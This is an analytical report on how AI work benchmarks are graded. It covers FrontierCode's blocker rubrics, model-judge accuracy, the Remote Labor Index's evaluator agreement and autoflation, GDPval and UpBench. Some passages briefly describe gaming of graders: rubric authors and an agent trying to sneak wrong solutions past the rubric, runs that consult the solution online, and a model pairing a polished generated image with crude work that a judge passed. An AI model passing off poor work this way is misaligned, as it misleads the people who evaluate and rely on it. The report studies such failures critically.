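Cognition calls a criterion a blocker if failing it would stop a maintainer from merging the patch. Correct behaviour is a blocker, but speed, scope and design can be too. Non-blockers are qualities such as readability that a maintainer would like but might not insist on. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

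Here is a small invented rubric for two patches to the day-counting function:

| Criterion | Blocker | Weight | Untidy patch | Patch with forty pasted lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the hidden tests | Yes | 4 | Met | Met |
| Includes a test that fails on the old code | Yes | 2 | Met | Met |
| Uses the library's existing leap-year rule | Yes | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Follows the project's naming style | No | 1 | Not met | Met |
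| Explains the change in a comment | No | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | | 80% | 0% |

Both patches meet criteria worth eight of the ten points, but only the first gets any credit. The rule keeps an agent from making up for a serious fault with neat comments. It also means one wrong verdict on a blocker can reduce a good patch's score to zero.

The pass rate for these two patches is 50%, and the average score is 40%. The average score can't be higher than the pass rate, because a failing patch gets zero and a passing one gets at most 100%. A FrontierCode score of 40% therefore means that at least 40% of the patches were mergeable, with the exact share depending on how many non-blockers the passing patches missed.

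### The LOG_WARNING patch

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a project written in C++. The agent has to write a helper function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning in the program. The helper must start each message with "warning:" and print it to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems, whether or not the user has asked for detailed output.

Some of the warnings run over several lines. Calling the helper for each line would repeat the prefix, so an agent can either pass all the lines in a single call or use the helper for the first line and print the rest directly to standard error. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently did the second. The user sees the same text either way, but one of the blockers requires the single call, so the patch failed.

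There are good reasons for this blocker. Developers usually add such a helper so they can change how warnings work in one place. If someone later made LOG_WARNING write to a file, the first line of these warnings would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The prompt also required the agent to put all warning logs in the helper, and the second line of a warning is arguably part of the warning.

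On the other hand, the prompt's more specific instruction was to replace messages that begin with "warning:", and the later lines don't begin that way. The fault depends on a future change that nobody had announced. A reviewer could point it out and the agent could probably fix it in a minute, but the patch gets the same score as one that doesn't compile.

Failing this patch is a false rejection if the grader is meant to measure whether the program behaves correctly. The verdict seems reasonable as a prediction that the maintainer would ask for changes before merging. The zero is harder to defend as a measure of the patch's value to the project, because so little work remained. The patch might well have passed under METR's more lenient standard, which counted patches over 80% of the way to being mergeable.

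### Requirements that the agent has to infer

FrontierCode's task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. The agent also receives the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, but it has to infer from the code much of what the maintainer wants.

Version 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, puts more weight on what the company calls thoroughness. Its thoroughness criteria cover faults that the prompt doesn't mention but that an agent should be able to find, such as the reported bug also occurring in a closely related part of the program. If the day-counting library also had a function for counting working days, with the same leap-year fault, a thorough agent would fix both.

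In a SWE-bench task, OpenAI's auditors would have called a check on the second function a wide test and counted it as a flaw in the task. FrontierCode deliberately includes such checks, on the theory that a good developer would look for the second bug without being told.

Whether such a criterion is fair depends on how easily a competent newcomer could infer it. The maintainer who decides this knows the code unusually well, and so may overestimate how obvious the second fault is. The agent also has to guess how thorough to be, because the scope limits penalise changes the maintainer considers unnecessary.

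### Trying to fool the rubric

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to get a wrong or incomplete solution past the rubric, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looks for further ways to cheat. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check that the rubric accepts it.

The author then writes four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%, to test whether the rubric separates good work from mediocre work. An experienced reviewer and a Cognition researcher check the result, and for a random subset of tasks the researchers solve the problem themselves. These checks go further than the control patches in Pigott's benchmark, but they still cover only mistakes and alternatives that someone thought of.

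Cognition reports an 81% reduction in errors but describes the figure in two ways. In one passage, the false positive rate, which covers only bad patches that pass, is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. In another, misclassifications, which would also include good patches that fail, are 81% lower than on other leading benchmarks.

At the error rates Datacurve found for Pro (8.5% false acceptances and 24% false rejections), grading 100 wrong and 100 correct patches would produce about 32 errors. Removing 81% of the false acceptances would leave about 26 errors, while removing 81% of all errors would leave about six.

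The figure comes from an analysis of agents' runs, but the launch post doesn't explain who decided which verdicts were wrong. It also concludes that FrontierCode gives the most accurate available ranking of models. That doesn't follow from a low average error rate unless the errors are similar for every model.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. An outside check is more desirable because Cognition sells Devin and so has an interest in the results. The newsletter criticalinsights recommends the benchmark but lists the private tasks and the subjective element in the grading among its caveats.

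The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) argues that writing a maintainer's judgement into a rubric makes it more consistent and easier to trace, but not objective. Traceability is useful because anyone who reads the LOG_WARNING criterion can disagree with it, whereas maintainers of live projects often close a request without explaining why.

### Scores from June to November 2026

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks, with 13.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7% and the open model Kimi K2.6 3.8%. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150.

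The larger sets contain the smaller ones, so these figures imply that Opus 4.8 averaged about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50, assuming the same settings produced all three scores. The headline figure of 13.4% therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks. A task can also rank among the hardest because its blockers are unfair.

With 50 tasks, the standard error of a 13.4% average could be as high as five points, and the launch charts had no error bars. Cognition ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers) and reported the level with the best average. This slightly favours models with more levels, since each level is another chance of a lucky result. With five equally good levels, luck could raise the reported average by up to about two points.

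Opus 4.8 led for one day. Claude Fable 5 then scored 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. In a chart described by criticalinsights, Fable 5's score rises from about 11.5% at low effort to about 31% at maximum effort, while GPT-5.5 stays at 5% to 6% at every effort level.

Version 1.1 changed the rules on internet use. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents may use the internet for legitimate purposes, but a run scores zero if the checks flag it for consulting a source that contains the solution. Models also run in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

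Version 2.0 draws on 55% more projects than before and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Cognition published scores on both versions for eight models:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
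| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 10.7 points to 27.8. SWE-2, presumably the successor to Cognition's own SWE-1.5, fell from third place to sixth, so the new version of the benchmark at least doesn't favor the company's model.

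The wider spread, which Cognition presents as an improvement, makes the models easier to tell apart, but some of it may come just from adding blockers. Suppose one model meets each blocker 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, independently. With five blockers per task, they pass 77% and 59% of tasks. With seven, they pass 70% and 48%, so the gap grows from 18 points to 22 although neither model has changed. A wider spread is useful if the added blockers reflect what maintainers care about, but the spread isn't evidence that they do.

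In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is 3.6 points above the earlier score of 45.5% on the same version. The first score, 13.4%, was for the 50 hardest tasks of version 1.0, which used different tasks and rubrics, so the rise from 13.4% to 49.1% is not a reliable measure of progress.

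### Solutions that differ from what the project merged

In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition says this is because its reviews often found subtle faults in the original changes. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

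Correcting these faults keeps the benchmark from rewarding the wrong behaviour, as the faulty gold patches in SWE-bench Verified can. But the project merged the original code with these faults, so a rubric that rejects that code has a stricter standard for "mergeable" than the decision it is supposed to reproduce. A maintainer who spends 40 hours on one task, with researchers asking for revisions, will notice things they would miss in an ordinary review. FrontierCode may therefore be better at measuring whether a patch deserves to be merged than whether a project would merge it.

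Grading the originally merged changes with the same rubrics would show how much stricter the rubrics are than the original reviews. METR used its gold patches for the same purpose. A model's 49.1% on FrontierCode would be about 11 points below the human changes if those scored 60%, but about 46 points below if they scored 95%.

### How often model judges agree with experts

Model judges apply FrontierCode's quality criteria and some of its scope limits, and a model also adapts the tests. The launch post gives no figure for how often the judges' verdicts match the maintainers' own, but other benchmarks that use rubrics give some idea.

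The closest case in coding is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch. Models grade the attempts against rubrics that the papers' authors helped to write, which contain 8,316 separate requirements. The researchers tested these judges by comparing their verdicts with human grades for a set of attempts. The best judge, which ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83. A perfect F1 score is 1, and the score falls when a judge withholds deserved passes or awards undeserved ones.

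*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a similar benchmark in medicine, grades a model's replies in 5,000 conversations about health using criteria that 262 physicians helped to write. GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, had an F1 score of 0.71 against physicians' verdicts on whether replies met the criteria, which looks worse than the result in coding. But the physicians also disagreed with one another, and in five of the seven subject areas GPT-4.1 agreed with them more closely than the average physician did.

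The accuracy of judges varied widely in measurements from 2026. The judges in the SWE-ABS study almost always agreed with people about altered programs, while the judge in *Catching One in Five* missed every confirmed defect in one batch of conversations. On the measure 1 − a − r, where 1 is perfect, Aggarwal and Hu's pair of judges scored 0.85 at telling clearly overspecified tasks from sound ones. The judges in Fiedler's study of biology answers scored between 0.09 and 0.53.

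The judges did best on clear cases and narrow questions, such as whether two programs do the same thing. "Does this code follow the project's conventions?" is vaguer, so a maintainer has to make it as specific as the LOG_WARNING criterion before a judge can answer it reliably. Writing such specific criteria may be impractical for some work. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects that include animations and architectural plans, uses human evaluators instead.

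Even a fairly accurate judge can cause many false rejections when several blockers depend on it. Suppose a patch should pass ten such blockers, and the judge wrongly fails each one 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the patch scores zero with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With 14 blockers, which is close to the increase in version 2.0, the probability is about 25%. False acceptances don't build up this way, because a patch with a single serious fault passes only if the judge misses that fault.

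Averaging over five runs reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct a systematic misreading. If a judge misreads a valid design as wrong and a model uses that design every time, the model will get zero in all five runs.

### Does a higher score lead to more merges?

Cognition claims that a maintainer would approve any pull request that meets a task's standards. A direct test would be to show maintainers a mix of patches that passed the rubrics, patches that failed them, and patches written by people, and ask which they would merge. The maintainers would need to have not written the rubrics, or at least not know the verdicts. No published study of FrontierCode seems to have done this.

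A temporary loss of access to one model provides some indirect evidence of how benchmark scores relate to merge rates. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, and until 1 July its Claude Code users mostly went back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8 on FrontierCode's hardest tasks and 11 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Yet the developers' merge rates barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a 17 November paper by Yining Hua of Harvard.

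Hua also looked at five model upgrades in 2026 and found no reliable rise in merged work. Adopting a coding agent made a much larger difference than switching to a better model.

FrontierCode's scores may still be meaningful. The hardest tasks may be a small part of what developers do. If they make up 5% of the work, a 16-point improvement on them raises the overall success rate by only 0.8 points, which would be very hard to detect. Developers also choose their tasks, so they could have put off the hardest ones until Fable 5 returned. They may also have spent more time correcting Opus 4.8's patches before submitting them, in which case the better model would have saved them work without changing what the projects merged.

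Pipeline Mag describes the evidence as observational and narrow. It does suggest that a buyer shouldn't expect a team's merged work to rise in proportion to a benchmark score, even when the benchmark measures whether a maintainer would merge the code. To find out whether the better model saves time, someone would have to record how long developers spend correcting each patch.

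## Client acceptance and payment as measures of success

Freelance work normally ends with a client accepting the result and paying for it. This seems a more direct test of whether the work is useful than a maintainer's decision about whether a patch belongs in a project, which usually involves no payment. But in benchmarks built on paid work, people rarely pay for what the AI produced.

Suppose the car-hire firm once paid a freelancer $400 for a one-minute advertising video, and an AI agent now makes its own version from the same instructions. Four different things might be taken as evidence that the AI's video is worth having:

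- The firm paid $400 for the freelancer's video.
- A trained evaluator watches the AI's video and decides that a reasonable client would accept it.
- An experienced video producer watches both versions and prefers the AI's.
- The firm pays for the AI's video.

The $400 price of the freelancer's video is not evidence that the AI's version is any good. The producer who evaluates the two videos has no money at stake and may not know what the firm cares about. The producer might prefer the AI's video even though both misspell the firm's name, or prefer the freelancer's even though the AI's would be acceptable to the firm. The firm buying the AI's video would be better evidence because the firm bears the consequences of a mistake, though a client can overlook a fault too.

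No client pays for the AI's work in the Remote Labor Index, GDPval, SWE-Lancer or UpBench. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, bases its main score on whether evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the work, and also records what the human version cost. OpenAI's GDPval bases its score on experts' preferences. SWE-Lancer (2025) credits a model with the price of a real freelance programming job if its patch passes tests that engineers wrote for the benchmark, or if it picks the same proposal as the original hiring manager. UpBench, from the freelance platform Upwork, uses jobs that clients paid people to do, and expert freelancers grade the AI versions against a rubric.

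### How the Remote Labor Index grades a project

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. Its 240 projects include product animations, floor plans, sound effects, web games and data dashboards. Grading works as follows:

1. Freelancers provide samples of their past work. The researchers recruited 358 people on Upwork, who supplied 550 projects for an average of $41 each. Most of the final 240 come from this pool.
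2. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the human deliverable, which is the finished work of the professional. The professional also reports the price and the hours it took.
3. The agent receives the brief, the input files and a list of file formats that the evaluators can open. It may not ask questions.
4. An evaluator reads the brief, studies the human deliverable and compares the AI's with it.
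5. The evaluator gives a 1 if a reasonable client would reject the AI's work, a 2 if it meets the brief as well as the human's and the client would accept it, and a 3 if it is also better overall.
6. Three evaluators judge independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3.

Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average, and evaluators were asked to take no more than 20. The human work had taken 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. Evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, and many AI deliverables had one when the benchmark launched. Some 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. One kind of failure was a video that ran for eight seconds when the brief asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluation times to rise as agents improve, because accepting a deliverable takes longer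 when the evaluator has to look for faults that may not be there.

The researchers first tried detailed rubrics but dropped them because a deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. FrontierCode's maintainers could turn "use the library's existing rule" into a criterion, but what makes a logo look amateurish is much harder to write down.

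However, no point on the three-point scale clearly fits an AI video that is slightly worse than the $400 one but still good enough for the firm. Under the instructions, evaluators should not penalise the AI for minor flaws that the human deliverable also has, which reduces the problem slightly. But the automation rate still leaves out a client who would happily take a plainer video for $20.

The comparison isn't blind, either, because evaluators know which deliverable is the AI's. Their training also covers typical AI faults, such as nonsensical text in images. This helps them find real problems, but it may also make them stricter. Giving some of the same projects to a second freelancer and grading the results the same way would be a useful check. When METR ran such a check on code, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Mazeika and colleagues report no equivalent figure, so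 it is hard to say what score a competent professional would get.

### What 94.4% agreement means

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a deliverable, and describe the process as highly reliable. But when nearly all the work is bad, evaluators who reject almost everything will agree most of the time even if they choose their few acceptances at random. The paper doesn't correct for this chance agreement. The estimates below are this report's own calculations, based on the paper's published figures.

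Suppose two evaluators each accept a share s of the outputs, independently of each other. They both accept an output s² of the time and both reject it (1 − s)² of the time, so their agreement by chance is the sum of the two. The usual correction, known as Cohen's kappa, is:

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 when evaluators agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. For an observed agreement of 94.4%, it depends heavily on s:

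| Share each evaluator accepts | Agreement by chance | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 95.1% | −0.15 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 41.3% | 51.5% | 0.88 |

If the evaluators had accepted only 2.5% of outputs, the best agent's score at launch, chance alone would have produced more agreement than the researchers observed. The evaluators must have accepted somewhat more than that. Every disagreement includes one acceptance, so two evaluators who disagree on 5.6% of outputs accept at least 2.8% on average.

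The acceptance rate and corrected agreement also have rough upper limits. The six agents in the main results had an average automation rate of 1.7%. Whenever two of the three evaluators accept an output, the majority accepts it, so any two can both have accepted at most about 1.7% of outputs. Adding the 2.8% gives an acceptance rate of at most 4.5% and a corrected agreement of at most 0.35. These limits could be somewhat higher if the researchers later overturned some acceptances or measured agreement on a different mix of outputs.

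The evaluators therefore agreed that most of the work was bad, but agreed much less about which pieces were good. After correcting for chance, they agreed about as much when comparing one AI's work with another's (0.36) as when judging acceptance. Their raw agreement on comparisons was much lower, at 56.9%, but each comparison had three options, so chance alone would give about 33%.

Two further checks make the launch scores more credible than this suggests. The researchers audited every deliverable the evaluators had accepted, to guard against false acceptances. To look for false rejections, two of them regraded the AI's work on 50 randomly chosen projects and found none. From this they calculate, with 95% confidence, that false rejections make up at most 5.8% of cases.

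The second check provides almost no evidence about how often good work is rejected, because fifty outputs from agents that succeed about 2% of the time contain only about one good one. Wrong rejections in 5.8% of cases would also be more than twice as common as acceptances of the best agent's work, at 2.5%.

The last row of the table shows that 94.4% agreement would be excellent for a model whose work evaluators accept 41.3% of the time. But Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the deliverables become more complex. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still listed the original 94.4% in July 2026, after scores had risen sixfold.

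### Work that the index leaves out

The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories. The researchers left out jobs that involve physical labour, a team, or conversation with the client, such as tutoring. They also excluded work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, and anything that evaluators couldn't open in a web browser, such as desktop programs. They removed most legal work because it contains personal information.

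These exclusions probably raise the scores on balance, since finding out what a client wants is often the hard part. The researchers also excluded content writing and related categories as uninformative because AI systems could already do many of those projects, and this lowers the scores. An automation rate of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelance work, and the true share could be higher or lower.

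Even in the remaining categories, the agent gets one attempt and can't ask questions or revise its work. The freelancers could presumably ask their clients questions, and the benchmark uses their final versions. METR's comparison of first-draft AI patches with finished human ones had the same imbalance.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

At launch, the six agents scored between 0.8% and 2.5%, or two to six of the 240 projects. Manus, a general-purpose agent, led Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by one project. If the 240 projects are treated as a sample of similar work, six successes are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 5%. Scale Labs publishes no confidence intervals for the automation rate.

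By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5's success rate had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The first published figure was 16.1%, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and based on the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. These rates correspond to 38 of 240 projects and 35 of 218, so evaluators accepted three of the remaining 22.

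In November 2026, the product page Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 41.3% for the new model, along with scores for three others:

| Agent | Source of the score | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Mazeika and colleagues | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Scale Labs | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Center for AI Safety | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Center for AI Safety | 8.3% | 20 |
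| Claude Fable 5 | Center for AI Safety | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 41.3% | 99 |

Part of the early rise comes from giving the agents more resources. In the first tests, no agent spent more than $30 on a project, and those using Scale AI's desktop set-up had one hour by default. In mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also inspected each deliverable as a demanding client might and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety says this loop improved results but doesn't publish scores without it, so it is unclear how much the models themselves contributed. However, a business can use the same tools, so the higher scores fairly describe what the whole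 system could do.

The rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is too large to be sampling error, since the 95% margin is about five points either way for Fable 5.1 and six for Fable 5.2. How much the rise means depends on who graded the work. Anthropic's product page doesn't identify the graders and refers readers to the model's system card for the methods.

The four scores probably cover the full benchmark of 240 projects, because each corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240. Only about a quarter of percentages with one decimal place do, so all four would match by chance less than 1% of the time. Only ten of the projects are public, so Anthropic would have needed help from the people who hold the other 230.

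Scale Labs runs the benchmark's manual evaluations and invites developers to submit models, so its evaluators are the most likely graders. But Scale Labs could instead have shared the projects and left the grading to Anthropic. The 41.3% is best treated as a developer-reported score, likely based on human grading, though this is unconfirmed.

The distinction matters because a model judge badly overstated earlier scores. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. It adjusted the judge's threshold until the acceptance rate matched the human one on four older agents, about 3%. On newer models, the judge was far too generous:

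| Model | Human evaluators | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

If the human verdicts are right, the judge passed at least 11% of Opus 4.8's bad work, compared with at most about 3% of the older agents'. The newer models' failures were harder to see. GPT-5.5, for instance, submitted an attractive bathroom picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model. The judge still ranked the models nearly correctly. Even if a similar judge produced the November scores, Fable 5.2's large lead is therefore probably real, though the 41.3% could be far too high.

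Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, argues that the result alone establishes that the model can handle previously impossible tasks. That is plausible, but the score doesn't quite show it. The other three models in Anthropic's comparison completed 43, 50 and 51 projects. If these hardly overlapped, the three models could together have completed all 99 that Fable 5.2 did. A list of the projects that Fable 5.2 completed and no earlier model had would show whether the claim is true.

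### Weighting projects by price

The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $20,000 animation equally. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also report "dollars earned", the total price of the human versions of the projects an agent completed. The name is misleading, since no client paid the agents anything. The prices for all the projects add up to $143,991:

| Agent at launch | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Share of the money |
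|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 (2.5%) | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 (2.1%) | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 (2.1%) | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 4 (1.7%) | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 (1.3%) | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 (0.8%) | $210 | 0.1% |

Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money. If all six projects it completed had a recorded price, their average price was about $287, compared with $633 for the whole benchmark. GPT-5 completed one fewer project than Grok 4 but earned $322 more.

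Weighting by price also makes the result depend on a few large projects. The most expensive one is worth $22,500, nearly 16% of the total. The cheaper half of the priced projects cost $200 or less each, so together they are worth at most about $22,800, and probably well below that because many cost much less than $200. An agent that completed only the most expensive project would therefore have an automation rate of 0.4% but probably earn more than one that completed the whole cheaper half.

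The prices are also less reliable than payment records. Professionals reported them from memory or their own records, and some are estimates of a fair price for redoing the work. About 5% of projects have no price. Most of the projects with a known date are from the five years before the benchmark came out, and the researchers didn't adjust the prices for inflation.

A high price doesn't always mean that a project is hard for an AI system. Price and working time are closely related in the data, but the Center for AI Safety found that the newer models did about as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. Current agents take minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. The gap between share of the money and share of the projects may therefore be smaller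 for the newer models than it was for Manus, though the mid-2026 announcement gives no dollar figures.

### Autoflation

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if clients can use AI where it works. They call this "autoflation":

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(cost(H), min over j of cost(AI_j)) / Σ cost(H)

Here cost(H) is the price of the human deliverable, and cost(AI_j) is the cost of running agent j on the project, or infinite if the agent failed. The formula takes the lowest cost of getting acceptable work for each project, adds these costs up, and compares the total with the price of having people do all the projects.

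Suppose a client needs a logo for $100, a video for $400 and a floor plan for $500. One agent makes an acceptable logo for $3, and every agent fails at the other two jobs. The lowest total cost is then $3 + $400 + $500 = $903 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 9.7%. Scale Labs' leaderboard page describes a similar measure called "cost savings", which averages the percentage saved on each project. In this example, the client saves 97% on the logo and nothing on the other two jobs, an average of 32%. This figure is higher only because it gives all three jobs equal weight, regardless of price.

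Adding more agents can raise autoflation but never lower it, because another option never makes the cheapest one more expensive. Autoflation is also sensitive to false acceptances. If evaluators wrongly pass one agent's floor plan, that project counts as solved from then on, no matter how many other agents failed. Mazeika and colleagues give this as a reason for auditing every acceptance.

The formula also assumes that the client knows in advance which agent will succeed. A real client has to pay for failed attempts and spend time checking the results. On a project at the median price of $200, trying an agent with a 2.5% chance of success saves $5 on average before these costs. An attempt cost $2.34 on average at launch, and an 11.4-minute check costs $5.70 if the client's time is worth $30 an hour, so the client loses about $3 on average.

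With a 41.3% chance, the average saving is about $83. After paying for the same check, the client still saves money if the attempt costs less than $77, a limit above the default $50 budget in the mid-2026 tests. But real checks could take longer, since the client has no finished human version to compare with. For a cheap project, the cost of checking can determine whether using AI is worthwhile.

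### Expert preferences in GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) developed GDPval at OpenAI to cover a different part of the economy, with tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and engineers. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work and supplied the finished product for each, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide presentation. Other experts in the same occupation compare the human product with the AI's without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

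In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying in 47.6% of comparisons. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model won or tied in 70.9%. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 completed at most 2.5% of projects.

The gap between GDPval's 70.9% and the Remote Labor Index's 2.5% is mostly due to the different kinds of work they test. GDPval is weighted towards documents, while much of the index consists of video, 3D models and audio. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as narrower and common to many professions. Projects in the index took people more than twice as long on average. The index also leaves out most of the writing that models already do well.

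A tie or a win in GDPval also means only that the expert thought the AI's document was at least as good as the human one, not that it was ready to use. An AI-written contract can win even if both versions leave out an essential clause, and it can lose to an excellent human version and still be usable. A 70.9% rate of wins and ties therefore isn't an estimate of the share of documents a client would accept, which could be higher or lower.

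Expert comparisons are slow, so OpenAI also trained a model to predict them. The model agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time. The gap is small, but agreement rates don't measure whether the model's errors favour one side. The Center for AI Safety quotes OpenAI's warning that the model is not a full substitute for experts.

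Recent scores mostly come from GDPval-AA, a version in which the company Artificial Analysis uses a model as the judge. Mowshowitz notes that Claude Opus 5.5 was still ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA in November 2026, although Fable 5.2 had completed almost twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index. The ranking of the two models evidently depends on whether they are measured by preferences for finished documents or by acceptance of whole projects.

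Anthropic's figures for AA-Briefcase, another benchmark of office work, show a similar split within one benchmark. It reports both a rubric score and an Elo rating, a scale based on which of two outputs the judge prefers:

| Model | Rubric score | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
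| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 meet almost the same share of the criteria, but on the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5's 131-point lead means the judge would prefer its work about 68% of the time. The judge may be noticing real qualities that the rubric leaves out, as the Remote Labor Index found with design, or it may just favor Opus 5.5's style. Neither column shows which explanation is right, though a buyer would want to know.

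The Remote Labor Index also rates agents on an Elo scale, with the human deliverables fixed at 1,000. A 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one. At launch, Manus had a rating of 509, which implies about a 5.6% chance of beating the human version, more than double its automation rate of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating implies a 3.3% chance, but its automation rate was 0.8%. The ratings combine comparisons among the agents with comparisons against people, so they are more useful for tracking progress among agents that fail almost everything than for estimating how often a client would accept the work.

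### When a client really pays

Clients spend a great deal on AI, but their payments seldom show whether a particular piece of work was good. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, regardless of the quality of the result. A firm that keeps paying presumably finds the model useful overall, but its bill doesn't show how many outputs it threw away or how much its staff had to repair.

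An AI system can also earn money without anyone judging its work. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office, where customers paid real money for snacks and other goods rather than for the model's work.

UpBench, created by Upwork's researchers, comes closer to a market test because it uses over 300 real jobs that clients had posted, accepted and paid for. Experienced freelancers broke each job down into acceptance criteria and graded the work of AI agents against them. The payment shows that a real client wanted the job done, whereas an invented task provides no such evidence. But the client paid for a human freelancer's work, and another freelancer later accepted or rejected the AI's version.

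UpBench also let the freelancers give an agent feedback and have it try again, and the agents then completed more of the jobs. This is closer to how clients and freelancers work together than the single attempt in the Remote Labor Index. But the feedback came from experts, whereas clients often hire a designer because they can't explain what is wrong with a layout.

Epoch AI instead judged AI work on jobs it regularly needs done, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the rubric. Hong later found that newer models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

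Epoch AI is judging work it would use itself, so it knows what it needs and has a reason to be demanding. A report that meets 65% of the requirements may still need so much checking that an employer would rather start again, so the score doesn't measure how much of the work was usable. However, Epoch AI is a single research organisation, and a small business with lower standards might be happy with the same report.

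Published trials in which clients bought finished work from an AI agent, and could refuse to pay for it, are hard to find. Such a trial would need to settle whether to tell clients that an AI did the work and how much to charge them, which benchmarks can ignore. If the car-hire firm knows that an AI made its video, it may offer less or look harder for faults. If it doesn't know, it may assume that a person checked the video's facts. The price also affects acceptance, since a firm that rejects a video at $400 might gladly pay $20 for it.

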